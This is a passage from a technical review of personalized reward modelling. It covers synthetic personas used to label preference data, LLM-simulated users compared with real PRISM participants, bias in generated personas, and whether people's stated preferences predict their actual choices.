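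Descriptions can also contain errors that tuning did not cause. Liu and colleagues examined summaries of someone who had chosen between posts on a forum for Hillary Clinton's supporters. The summary from the untrained Qwen3-8B listed gun control as a central concern, although the person had rejected the long post about it. It also described the person as valuing experience above charisma, although one of the chosen posts called for a charismatic candidate. The summary from an earlier version of AlignXplore described the person as disliking humour, although the chosen posts included several jokes. Liu and colleagues present AlignXplore+ as better supported by the evidence, but the reasoning it generated before its first summary contains the same mistake about humour.

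A summary can avoid being wrong by being vague. One that PLUS generated for a PRISM participant describes a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity", which would fit almost anyone. Vague summaries like this do little harm, but they do little to help a reward model score answers differently for different people.

The most direct way to check a description is to ask the person it describes, but few studies do. Arora and colleagues asked 20 LinkedIn employees to rate the factual accuracy of their own summaries, and the average rating was 4.05 out of 5. The volunteers worked for the company that built the system and probably had fuller profiles than most members, which would have left fewer gaps to fill with guesses.

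## Training on invented people

Training a reward model to use descriptions requires data from many people, each with a description and a good number of recorded choices. Few datasets have both. PRISM does, but most Chatbot Arena users leave too few choices to be useful. Kirk and colleagues point out that most older preference datasets lack stable user identifiers or include little information about who made each choice. The newer Community Alignment dataset has 233,000 comparisons from people in five countries.

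Preferences are much cheaper to collect from invented people than from real ones. A language model can write a synthetic persona and then predict which of two answers that person would prefer, as often as a developer likes. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) produced about 1.4 million examples this way in *FSPO*. They recommend the approach for new products with no user history and for settings such as medicine where storing detailed profiles is risky. The approach assumes that the model's predictions are close to what a real person fitting the description would choose.

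### From a persona to a labelled pair

Most synthetic datasets follow roughly the same recipe:

1. **Sample personas.** Start from a few traits, such as age and country, and have a language model expand them into a description.
2. **Sample prompts.** Take questions from an existing dataset or have a model write them.
3. **Generate contrasting answers.** The two answers must differ in some way that people could disagree about.
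4. **Label in character.** A model reads the persona and picks the answer that person would prefer.
5. **Filter.** Discard pairs whose label changes when the answers swap places, along with personas that contradict themselves.

One example from FSPO begins with the persona of a 46-year-old Asian woman, a journalist who reports on social issues. The persona also mentions sustainable practices, learning new skills, sincere friendships and Feng Shui. The prompt is a request for a film for family night. A model proposed different viewpoints, including choosing a little-known independent film over the mainstream and choosing something educational. The first viewpoint led to an answer recommending *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*, a New Zealand comedy about a boy on the run with his foster uncle. The second led to an answer recommending a documentary about trees. The finished record contains the persona,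 the prompt and both answers, with the comedy labeled as the journalist's chosen answer and the documentary as the rejected one.

Nothing in the persona settles this choice. Someone who cares about sustainability and likes learning things might well have picked the trees.

### How FSPO varies its users

FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write answers that suit a person after reading up to eight of that person's past choices. There is no separate reward model, but the trained model can serve as one. The score of an answer is

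r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the trained model's probability of writing the answer, π₀ is the probability before preference training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it.

The plan for making the model work for real users comes from robotics. Engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds with randomly varied properties, hoping the real world will look like one more variation. Singh and colleagues treat each invented user as one of these worlds. For general questions, they made 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, gender and location. Some questions could come from anyone, while others depend on a trait, such as a question about retirement from an older person.

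The answers also needed variety, because a language model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical in meaning, ten answers from one small model averaged 0.94 even at a high randomness setting. Writing each answer from a different viewpoint lowered this to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

A short persona also leaves many choices open. If it doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might favour a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues therefore had a model such as GPT-4o go through a set of pairs for each persona. Where the persona didn't settle a choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona that would lead a later reader to the same answer. It then relabelled the pairs using the longer persona. To check the result,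 the researchers had GPT-4o label each pair ten times and measured the entropy of the labels, which is 0 when they all agree and 0.69 when they split evenly. The entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which for a single pair is like going from a 66–34 split to about 97–3.

The random picks probably explain why the finished personas read like lists of unrelated tastes. Singh and colleagues argue that random picks make the users less stereotyped, since a persona can combine almost any preferences. But real people's tastes tend to be correlated, and a model relies on those correlations to infer an unstated preference from a stated one. Training on such consistent labels can also make a reward model far too confident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 97–3 split corresponds to a gap of ln(97/3) ≈ 3.5 between the two scores, but if real people who fit the same description would split 60–40, the gap should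 be 0.41.

In the last check, Singh and colleagues compared the labels that different users gave to the same pairs and regenerated the data when users disagreed too much. The data is meant to include some disagreement, but a model trained on users with nothing in common would learn nothing it could apply to a new user.

### Writing a description first

FSPO has an optional intermediate step in which the model writes a description of the user from their past choices, then answers with both the choices and the description in its input. The researchers sample several descriptions and train the model to favour the ones closest in meaning to the user's true persona, which is available during training because the users are invented. PLUS instead rewards a description for predicting choices, so it doesn't need a known persona.

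The table shows how often each method's answer to an invented user beat the original Llama model's answer. An LLM judge that was given the user's true persona chose the better answer.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model with past choices in the prompt | 63.2 |
| Model trained on pooled preferences | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9 |

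The pooled model had no information about the user and still won 72.4% of the time, so most of FSPO's advantage over the original model came from better answers in general. FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons with one past choice, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it needed more than four to do better than the pooled model.

Singh and colleagues take the 90.3% as a sign that the model effectively recovers the true description, but their own example is less convincing. The true persona is a 53-year-old North American travel blogger who likes spontaneous adventures, van life and dark humour. The generated description portrays a thoughtful, nature-loving person who values human connection above material wealth. It leaves out the blogging, van life and dark humour, and would fit many people. A description can apparently lead to answers the judge prefers without identifying the person very well.

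### FSPO's study with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, split evenly across genders and continents. Participants first chose between pairs of answers to nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as examples of their preferences. They then saw 11 new questions, each with an answer from FSPO and one from a comparison model in random order. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original Llama model and 72.3% with a model trained to imitate answers from the same synthetic data.

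Singh and colleagues kept the answers to about 250 words each, removed formatting and matched the number of viewpoints in each pair, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the result. The questions were harmless requests for recommendations on subjects such as travel. The researchers deliberately avoided politics and religion, so the result is little evidence of how the method would handle those subjects.

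The study shows that training on invented people can produce answers that real people like, but not that they liked the answers because they were personalized. In simulation, the pooled model beat the original 72.4% of the time with no user information, but nobody tested it on the participants. FSPO's 68.2% could therefore in principle come entirely from general improvements. Showing each participant some answers written for a different participant would have separated the two explanations. The study also didn't test the description step separately with real people.

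An appendix reports that FSPO, used as a reward model on real preferences from PRISM, picked the preferred answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. That gap is surprisingly large for PRISM, where P-GenRM's best score was 68.1% on a harder selection of pairs. Overlap between pairs may explain it. If someone prefers answer A to B and B to C, a model given both choices can infer that the person prefers A to C. The figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the examples and the test pairs came from different conversations.

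### Three other ways to invent a preference

FSPO starts with a person and works towards a choice. An earlier dataset, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, also starts with a person but rewrites an answer to suit them. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, work backwards from an existing choice to someone who might have made it. PersonaGym, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, simulates whole conversations. (It is unrelated to a 2024 role-playing benchmark, also called PersonaGym, that *PersonaEval* (2026) cites.)

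| | Source of the persona | Source of the preference | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | American census records, expanded by GPT-4 | The persona always prefers the answer rewritten for it | 1,586 personas, 317,200 pairs |
| Balepur and colleagues | Inferred from answers in existing data | The persona prefers the answer it came from | About 3,800 training prompts |
| Ma and colleagues | Sampled from a bank of traits | A follow-up request means dissatisfaction | About 2,000 personas, over 10,000 conversations |

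PERSONA's demographics are more realistic than most because they come from individual census survey records rather than separate totals for age, income and so on. The researchers used GPT-4 to filter out inconsistent combinations, which removed about 8.5% of them. They then added personality scores, values and habits, and took 3,868 contentious prompts from PRISM. They paired personas and prompts at random so that a model couldn't predict a persona's opinion from the subject of the prompt.

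GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to fit it. The dataset treats the rewrite as the answer the persona prefers, and GPT-4 agreed 96% of the time when it judged the two answers in character. But one answer is always generic and the other tailored to somebody, so a reward model trained on these pairs could score very well by favouring whichever answer looks tailored, regardless of whom it suits. RPR and FSPO avoid this shortcut because either answer in a pair could suit someone.

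To check the labels, 80 people each played one of 20 personas and chose between answers. Cohen's kappa between their choices and GPT-4's was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were imitating the personas too, so the result shows that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas of what a character would choose. That similarity could also come from a shared stereotype.

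Balepur and colleagues use the losing answers in ordinary preference data. A language model reads both answers to a prompt and writes a one-sentence persona for someone who would prefer each. For example, when someone wants to take brownies to a cake sale, most people prefer the simple answer, but a practical person might prefer the other one because it also explains the packaging. GPT-4o, acting as judge, matched the personas written by Llama 405B to the intended answers 91% of the time. Three doctoral students who rated 80 personas found those for the losing answers plausible, but expected them to apply to somewhat fewer people.

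This yields two personas with opposite preferences over the same pair, which is what a description-conditioned reward model needs. Balepur and colleagues instead used the personas to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write answers. The 91% would also overstate how useful such personas are for prediction, because the model that wrote each persona was given the preferred answer. To reduce this problem in their own tests, the researchers also used personas from similar prompts.

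The gains were larger for people with less common tastes. Compared with a model that had learned from the same preferences without personas, the new model's average improvement in personalization and quality was 13.4 for personas based on winning answers and 23.7 for those based on losing ones. A score of 0 means the two models win equally often, and 100 means the new one wins every comparison that isn't a tie. Eight students also wrote 144 personas and rated the answers themselves. Training with personas clearly helped on one of two sets of questions and made little difference on the other. Each student wrote three personas per question, so most of the personas can't have described the student who wrote them, and the ratings measure how well the model follows a description more than how well it serves the student.

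PersonaGym uses three language models. One plays the user, one plays the assistant, and a "distractor" adds typos or contradictions to the user's messages or removes details. The system hides some of the persona's traits and turns the rest into instructions for the simulated user, who talks to the assistant until satisfied. The previous turn counts as a failure if the user asks for a change and as a success if the conversation stops. A conversation costs about $0.25 at GPT-5.2's prices.

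Ma and colleagues describe their users as having dynamic preferences, but each simulated user's instructions stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the amount the user has revealed changes. A user may object to a long answer only after seeing one, as people often do. Real changes of mind enter only as noise from the distractor. The success labels work because the simulated user follows up only when dissatisfied, whereas a real person may be happy with a risotto recipe and still ask which wine goes with it. Annotators gave the noisy messages 4.94 out of 5 for plausibility and agreed with 89% of the success labels, but they were judging whether the conversations looked realistic, which is easier than predicting what a particular person would say.

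### GPT-4o in place of the PRISM participants

Researchers can test whether a language model can choose on behalf of a described person when that person exists. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o stand in for the 530 participants in two ways. In the test described earlier, it read a person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The accuracy comparison excludes trials with technical errors and covers 1,855 rankings from 497 people.

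| | GPT-4o reads the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own | The participants themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Kendall's τ with the person's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| First-placed model ranked best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
| Last-placed model ranked best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

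Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. Four models form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by six. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.22 means that 61% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would give 50% on average. Participants' rankings matched the numerical ratings they gave in the same session on about 79% of pairs. That is a demanding standard, since people would probably agree with themselves less after a week.

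The overall scores were almost perfect because individual errors largely cancel out. A simulator that gave every participant the average person's ranking would get the overall order right without capturing how any individual differs from the average. A high correlation is also fairly easy to achieve with only four models, yet the version given real conversations still swapped the top two. Simulated users may be good enough to predict which of two assistants most people will prefer, but training a personalized reward model depends on the differences between people, which is where the simulation was weakest.

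GPT-4o's bias towards the first conversation in its input was stronger when it held the conversations itself. It was then about six times as likely to favour the model that came first as the one that came last, whereas people slightly favoured the last. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any one model overall, but each choice the bias determines is still a wrong label for the person being simulated. Singh and colleagues label each pair in both orders and discard inconsistent results, which removes many of these errors.

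Within each type of conversation, simulated users were also much more similar to one another than real users were, and the difference was largest for conversations about emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o tended to raise standard debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. A reward model trained on such data would be exposed to little of the variation among real people's conversations.

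Simulated users didn't write like people either. On a scale from 1 to 10, an automated grader gave their messages 2.3 for naturalness and 3.4 for flattery and excessive agreement, while real messages got 7.3 and 1.2. Simulated users also often repeated phrases from their profiles word for word. This makes it easy to learn to write descriptions from synthetic conversations, because the users keep stating their preferences, which real users rarely do.

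When a real user became more flattering, the assistant tended to become more flattering on the next turn, but with a simulated user it tended to become slightly less flattering. Small differences like this can build up in datasets like PersonaGym's, where later messages depend on earlier ones.

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a profile and instructions, and they note that newer methods, which train simulators on human behaviour, may do better. The results still apply fairly directly to FSPO, because its labels depend on the same model. The profiles were also incomplete, so some of the errors were unavoidable. But this incompleteness is another difference from synthetic data, where researchers can keep adding to a persona until it determines nearly every choice.

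### Bias in the personas

Errors can enter before any labelling, when a language model writes the persona. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas of Americans, and asked them more than 500 questions. They compared four kinds of persona. The simplest had only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a language model. The second added facts such as income and education, chosen from fixed lists. The third added subjective details such as political affiliation and hobbies, and the fourth was a free-form description.

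The more the language model wrote, the further the simulated opinions moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied both the personas and the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real results of the 2024 presidential election, while the free descriptions produced a Democratic win in every state. All four kinds of persona started from the same demographics, so the difference must come from the added text and how the voting model interpreted it. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

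The bias extends to everyday preferences that a reward model has to predict. Personas with more generated detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap one, a humanities degree over a science degree, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There was no human data to compare these answers with, so they show a shift in preferences but not how far those preferences are from real people's. The descriptions were also cheerful, with words like "love", "proud" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. A reward model trained on these personas would have few examples of users who are broke, fed up and want a blunt answer.

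FSPO's published examples show some of the same tendencies. Its three sample personas, chosen to illustrate diversity, are a painter from Asia, a Swiss financial analyst and a young African activist. The analyst and the activist both care about sustainability, the painter loves nature, and the painter and the analyst both like films about social issues. Three personas are too few to judge all 1,500 by, but varying age, gender and country evidently doesn't guarantee varied tastes.

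More detail can help. *DeepPersona* (2025) builds long profiles from a catalogue of attributes drawn from real-world text, and reports better personalization and closer matches to survey answers. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compares simulated answers with real distributions of personality scores. Adding personas brought models closer to the human distribution, but public persona collections reduced the error only moderately. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43% aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

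### One model as author, labeller and judge

In PERSONA, GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts of the profiles and both answers, then chose between the answers. In FSPO, GPT-4o wrote questions, helped refine the personas, labelled the pairs and judged the results, although several other models supplied answers. The test in such a study measures how well the trained model has learned how the labelling model portrays people. If that portrayal is wrong, the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, so the errors don't lower the score.

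GPT-4o's choices matched real people's on 61% of pairs when it read the PRISM-X conversations. If a labelling model were that accurate, a reward model that reproduced 95% of its labels would score 95% on a synthetic test. The reward model would agree with real people when it copied a correct label or departed from a wrong one. If its departures were unrelated to the labelling model's mistakes, it would agree with them on 0.95 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.39 ≈ 60% of pairs. Better training would raise the synthetic score towards 100% but the score with real people only to 61%.

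FSPO's win rate over the original model was 82.6% with invented users and 68.2% with real ones. Circularity is one likely reason for the drop, but the human study also used different questions and stricter controls on the answers, so how much circularity contributed is unknown. A judge from another model family would catch some errors, but not the ones that models share. The leftward drift in Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, persisted through most changes of model. PersRM-R1 avoids part of the problem by using texts from real authors, though a language model still wrote many of its counterexamples. For a model trained entirely on invented people, the most informative test is whether it predicts real people's choices better than a pooled model does.

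## Whether stated preferences predict choices

A stated preference is what someone says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices or ratings imply they want. These can differ in a real person, who may ask for short answers and then keep picking long ones. An invented user's words and choices mostly agree because one persona supplies both. A user description can draw on either kind of preference. PRISM's importance ratings are stated preferences, whereas SynthesizeMe and PLUS infer preferences from choices.

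Suppose someone writes "I like short answers" and then picks the longer answer in seven of ten pairs. The person may be wrong about what they like. The researcher may have measured the wrong thing, if the person meant "free of padding" and the researcher counted words. The preference may depend on context, so that the person wants a short answer about train times but a long one about a diagnosis. The choices may also be noisy, since someone with no preference about length would pick the longer answer in at least seven of ten pairs about 17% of the time.

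The remedy depends on why stated preferences fail to predict choices. A clearer question can fix a mismatched measure, a conditional description ("short, except on medical questions") can account for context, and collecting more choices reduces noise. Of these explanations, only poor self-knowledge is a reason to set aside what the person said.

When stated preferences and choices conflict, it isn't obvious that the choices should take priority. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews earlier findings that people prefer answers that agree with them, that assertive answers seem more factual than they are, and that models trained to imitate human raters favour longer answers. Someone might ask an assistant to find the flaws in their argument, then give the top rating to the answer that praised it. They might disown that preference on reflection. Stated preferences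 have a different weakness. Psychologists in the 1970s described how people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements, and often explain them with a plausible theory of what should have mattered. Pairwise accuracy ignores the question of which to trust, because it counts the recorded choice as correct by definition.

### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

Chen and colleagues compared the stated preferences of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers to opening prompts. Participants had stated their preferences by rating how important it was that answers be factual, helpful, fluent, safe, creative, varied in viewpoint and in line with their values. Because many people had rated nearly every attribute as highly important, the researchers measured each importance rating relative to that person's average.

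For each of the seven attributes, they also wrote a text proxy, a simple calculation meant to measure that attribute in an answer. The proxy for "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalised words, and the one for "safe" counts phrases such as "consult a" and "be careful". They added five features that the survey did not cover: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

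The analysis compares answers to the same prompt. In simplified form,

rating = (β + γ × priority) × feature + other terms,

where β is the weight the average person puts on a feature and γ is how much that weight changes with the person's stated priority. Relevance to the prompt, the proxy for helpfulness, has a β of 3.69: an answer one standard deviation more relevant gets 3.69 more points out of 100. Its γ is 0.69, so a person whose priority for helpfulness is one standard deviation higher would give that answer 4.38 more points. If γ were zero, the stated priority would carry no information about the weight.

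Across the seven attributes, γ averaged 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Helpfulness came closest to an exception, but after correction for testing seven attributes, its γ was statistically significant only when the researchers used the raw importance ratings instead of the relative ones.

Features missing from the survey influenced choices a good deal. Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. The median answer had 57 words because of PRISM's length instruction, so the length result shows only that people preferred the longer of several short answers.

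### A better measure finds a link

The proxies were poor measures, so the weak result for stated priorities is not good evidence that people don't know what they value. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite answer on the same seven attributes. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual they found the answer, with a standardised association of 0.01. For length, the association was 0.09. Cautious phrases had no detectable connection with perceived safety. A participant who cares about facts could therefore prefer answers that seem factual without favouring those with a high density of numbers.

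Chen and colleagues tried two measures closer to people's perceptions. One combined all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' perceptions of each attribute, and γ averaged 0.42. The other used only the reputation of the model that wrote the answer, meaning how factual, safe or creative other participants had found that model's answers, and γ averaged 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who ranked factuality high gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found factual.

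The seven reputations are strongly correlated across the 21 models, but two checks suggest that they reflect more than a single impression of overall quality. When the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06. When they removed the part that all seven reputations share, the average γ was 0.29, still clearly above zero. Some of the reputations' advantage over the text measures could come from averaging over many raters, which makes reputations steadier than anything computed from one short answer.

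Mismatched measures therefore explain part of the gap, and stated priorities do have some meaning. But the effect is small, at less than one point on a 100-point scale on which the best and worst answers to the same prompt were typically 52 points apart. It is also of limited use to a reward model. Developers training an assistant usually compare several answers from the same model, which all have the same reputation, so the term cancels out of the Bradley–Terry reward difference. To use the stated priority, the reward model would have to detect the perceived quality from the text, and the text measures in this study did that poorly.

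### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once. Each participant's score was the share of their other conversations in which they asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which they asked for longer ones.

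This score tracked the weight people put on length. The weight fell by 6.16 points as the score rose from 0 to 1. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a length weight of roughly 2.5 instead of 5.6. Such a person still gives somewhat higher ratings to longer answers, so taking the request literally and always preferring the shorter one would lead a reward model to the wrong choice more often than not. (This assumes that the relationship is a straight line, and few participants made requests that often.)

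The link between comments and the length weight held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations (coefficient −3.50), so the comments have some predictive value. Comments from the same conversation had no detectable link with that conversation's length weight. This is odd, because that link should have been the strongest if people were simply reporting judgements they had just made.

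The relative importance ratings added no detectable information about length once the requests were in the model, which makes sense because nobody had asked participants about length. A concrete request names the feature that the reward model has to weigh, which fits the trade-off that Pitis and colleagues describe between general profiles and specific criteria. Asking people about length in advance might not work as well, because these requests came from people who had just read several answers and knew what annoyed them.

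The search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that an independent coder identified in a sample of the comments, and the coder agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged. Many people ask for more detail indirectly, for example by wishing for more examples. A language model would presumably catch more of these requests.

### Predicting the next choice

A statistical link between words and weights doesn't guarantee better predictions, so Chen and colleagues predicted how each of the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations would rank the answers in a conversation held back from training. A pooled model that used the text features and the identity of the model behind each answer got 65.8% of pairs right. The researchers then added one kind of information at a time.

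| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Importance ratings combined with model reputations | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Similarity to the person's written wishes for an AI | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Comments from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
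| The person's own feature weights, learned from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| The person's taste for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Comments were the only personal information with an interval entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for the dozen comparisons they made. A gain of 0.13 points is one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Replacing the linear pooled model with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, gained more than eight times as much without using any information about the person.

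The result for written wishes deserves less weight than the others because the researchers converted each wish and each answer into vectors and measured how similar they were in meaning. By that measure, "please don't lecture me about safety" is fairly similar to a lecture about safety. A reward model that reads the sentence could do better, although such statements gave o3 only a small and uncertain gain in the P-GenRM tests.

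That explanation does not apply to the importance ratings. The researchers tried them in four ways, including with gradient boosting, which can pick up complicated interactions, and none produced a detectable gain.

### The limits of six conversations

Another possible explanation for the disappointing results on people's own choices is that the median participant had only six conversations. Chen and colleagues found that people do differ in stable ways, most clearly in how much they favour longer answers. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people consistently favour shorter answers. But each person's weight also varied by about 0.17 from one conversation to another, as much as it varied between people. Part of this variation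 was predictable, since people rewarded length more when their prompt was long or the topic controversial.

These differences are hard to measure for any one individual. When the researchers estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. This is little evidence against stable tastes, because histories this short give nearly useless estimates even when such tastes exist. The researchers simulated participants who had stable tastes of the estimated size and as many conversations as the real participants, and for length the correlation was still only 0.04.

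The simulation also gives a rough idea of how much history would be enough. Each half contained about three conversations. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, each half would need about 65 for the two estimates of a person's length weight to correlate at 0.5, though a better estimation method might need fewer. Regular users of an assistant build up histories that long, but they don't rate up to four answers to every opening prompt.

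Accuracy did not clearly rise with the number of earlier conversations, but few participants had more than five, so the study leaves open whether a long record of choices would improve predictions. The evidence for stable tastes also depends on one statistical model, and a simpler method with fewer assumptions could not confirm stable tastes in response length. The data come from late-2023 models. Participants stated their priorities only once, so it is unknown how much those priorities would have changed in a month.

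Having only a short history for each person is a weaker defence of the importance ratings, because they can be used without any history. The researchers pooled data from more than a thousand people to learn how priorities relate to weights. Longer records for each person would make the test more precise, but would not make the ratings more informative.

### Self-ratings and inferred descriptions

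In the PLUS experiments, Nam and colleagues trained one reward model on learned summaries and another that used each person's own importance ratings, the same ones discussed above, as the user description. On new conversations with PRISM participants who had contributed training data, the ratings model scored 62.6%, the summary model 62.9%, and an ordinary pooled model 59.8%.

The apparent gain of almost three points from self-ratings is not strong evidence against the previous result. There were only about a thousand test pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The pooled model was also a weak baseline. Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of scores for each answer without any information about the user, and it scored 61.8%. Self-ratings beat that by 0.8 points and learned summaries by 1.1, and neither gain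 is reliably different from zero.

A summarizer trained on people's past choices did no better, within the margin of error, than eight numbers from a survey. This result is more informative about how the two kinds of description compare than about whether either one helps. It also doesn't show that the two contain the same information, because a model given both might do better than a model given only one. Nam and colleagues did not report results for a model given both.

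One of their examples shows how a summary might help where ratings can't. A participant gave six of the eight attributes a score of 100 and the other two 87 and 89. The participant asked which gender is more important and got two answers that both declined to choose. One was a brief apology, and the other went on to explain that gender roles vary across cultures. Ratings near 100 for everything don't favour either answer. According to the summary, the participant likes detailed explanations and dislikes simplistic ones, which favours the second answer, the one the participant chose. However, the example is hand-picked, and most people would probably have chosen the same answer.

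Nam and colleagues also used the self-rating model as a judge. It picked answers GPT-4o wrote with a PLUS summary over GPT-4o's default answers 72% of the time. This figure measures how well the answers fit the model's reading of people's stated preferences, and the model had predicted only 62.6% of actual choices. The users in this comparison were also new to the system, and nobody asked them which answer they preferred.

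Ryan and colleagues compared stated preferences with those shown in choices, without predicting any choices. SynthesizeMe wrote its personas without access to PRISM participants' written statements of what they wanted from an AI model. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether a persona and a statement were a strong match. Personas written by Llama 70B matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time, compared with about 46–47% for a randomly selected user. Matches with the user's own statement fell to 50.2% with Llama 8B and 26.5% with Llama 3B, and only the 70B model's advantage over random pairing was statistically significant.

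The personas are therefore only weakly related to what people say they want. Suppose a persona and a statement are equally likely to belong to the same person or to two different people. If the judge rates them a strong match, the chance that they belong to the same person rises from 50% to only about 55%. Almost half of the random pairings were also rated strong matches, because so many personas and statements mention accuracy, clarity and balance. When a persona and a statement disagree, this test can't show whether the persona describes the person's choices inaccurately or the person chose differently from what they said.

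### Sixty readers and their taste in prose

PRISM gives few choices per person and asks about qualities that most people value. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices per person in an area where tastes differ more. They paid 60 people to fill in a survey and then pick the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, an online writing forum and language models. The survey asked how much people read, why they read, which genres they enjoy and how much they care about twelve qualities, such as original style or a gripping plot.

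Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14). The researchers then tried to predict a reader's choices from the survey information (which also included demographics), from that reader's other choices, or from both. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from readers whose other choices were in the training data.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy (%) |
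|---|---|---|
| 90 of the reader's own choices | Fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model | 75.7 |
| 90 of the reader's own choices | Logistic regression | 62.4 |
| 90 of the reader's own choices | SynthesizeMe profile, read by o4-mini | 61.4 |
| Survey | Prompted o4-mini | 61.4 |
| Survey | Network that predicts each reader's logistic regression weights | 62.4 |
| Survey | ModernBERT fine-tuned on all readers | 54.4 |

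The 75.7% in the first row is probably inflated, so it supports Chung and colleagues' conclusion that stated preferences were of limited use less strongly than it appears to. The researchers tested the model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best test accuracy, and each test had only ten pairs. If they chose the best pass separately for every test, as their description suggests, a model that guessed at random after each pass would average about 74%. The real model's predictions won't have changed that much between passes, so the inflation is smaller, but it could still account for much of the model's lead. Logistic regression involved no such selection and did about as well as the best methods that used the survey.

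However, the survey may contribute little to the accuracy of the predictions that use it. With no information about any reader, o4-mini predicted the majority choice of the three readers about as well as the best trained model, which was right 67.7% of the time. The readers' agreement implies that any two of them made the same choice on roughly 57% of pairs, and that a typical reader sided with the majority about 78% of the time. A model that is right about the majority 68% of the time should therefore match an individual reader on about 0.68 × 0.78 + 0.32 × 0.22 ≈ 60% of pairs. That is within two or three points of every row in the table except the first and last. This figure is an estimate, because the study didn't test how well a model with no personal information predicts individual choices.

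Chung and colleagues suggest that the questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or that people's answers may contradict their choices. It also seems likely that the survey didn't match the task, since a 150-word passage is too short to show a gripping plot. Some answers did fit the choices. In one group of nine readers who made similar choices and tended to prefer suspenseful passages, all had listed crime, mystery or thrillers among their favourite genres. Other answers, such as reading to "expand my world view", were too common to help. The survey also had no question about one of the clearest patterns in the choices, which was that only six of the 60 readers preferred human-written passages to AI-written ones overall.

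*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) suggests that people often choose badly between describing their preferences and demonstrating them. In an experiment on economic decisions, participants made some choices and wrote a prompt, then picked one of two AI agents to decide for them. One agent followed the prompt and the other learned from the choices. People mostly picked the agent they believed would match them better, but they often misjudged which one that was and greatly overestimated the difference between the two. The study also found that many people struggled to put their preferences into words, and that a few choices could be an effective substitute.

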